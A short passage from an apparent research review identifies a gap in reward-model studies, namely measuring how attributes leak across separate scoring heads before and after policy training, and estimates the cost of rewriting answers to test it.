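No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a reward model with separate heads on matched pairs and measured its full leakage table before and after training a policy on its scores. The two studies that deleted features used single-score reward models and tested features that a program can delete cleanly, such as formatting and summaries, rather than criteria such as relevance or accuracy. *Multi-Crit* tests conflicts between criteria, but on a fixed set of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports reward models' accuracy on the starting policy's own answers, but doesn't separate one attribute's effect from another's.

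The cost of rewriting is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice. At that rate, rewriting 1,000 answers twice for each of three attributes, at each of five stages of training, would cost about $36. The cost may be higher if a policy's answers are longer than movie reviews, and people would have to check that the edits changed only the intended attribute.
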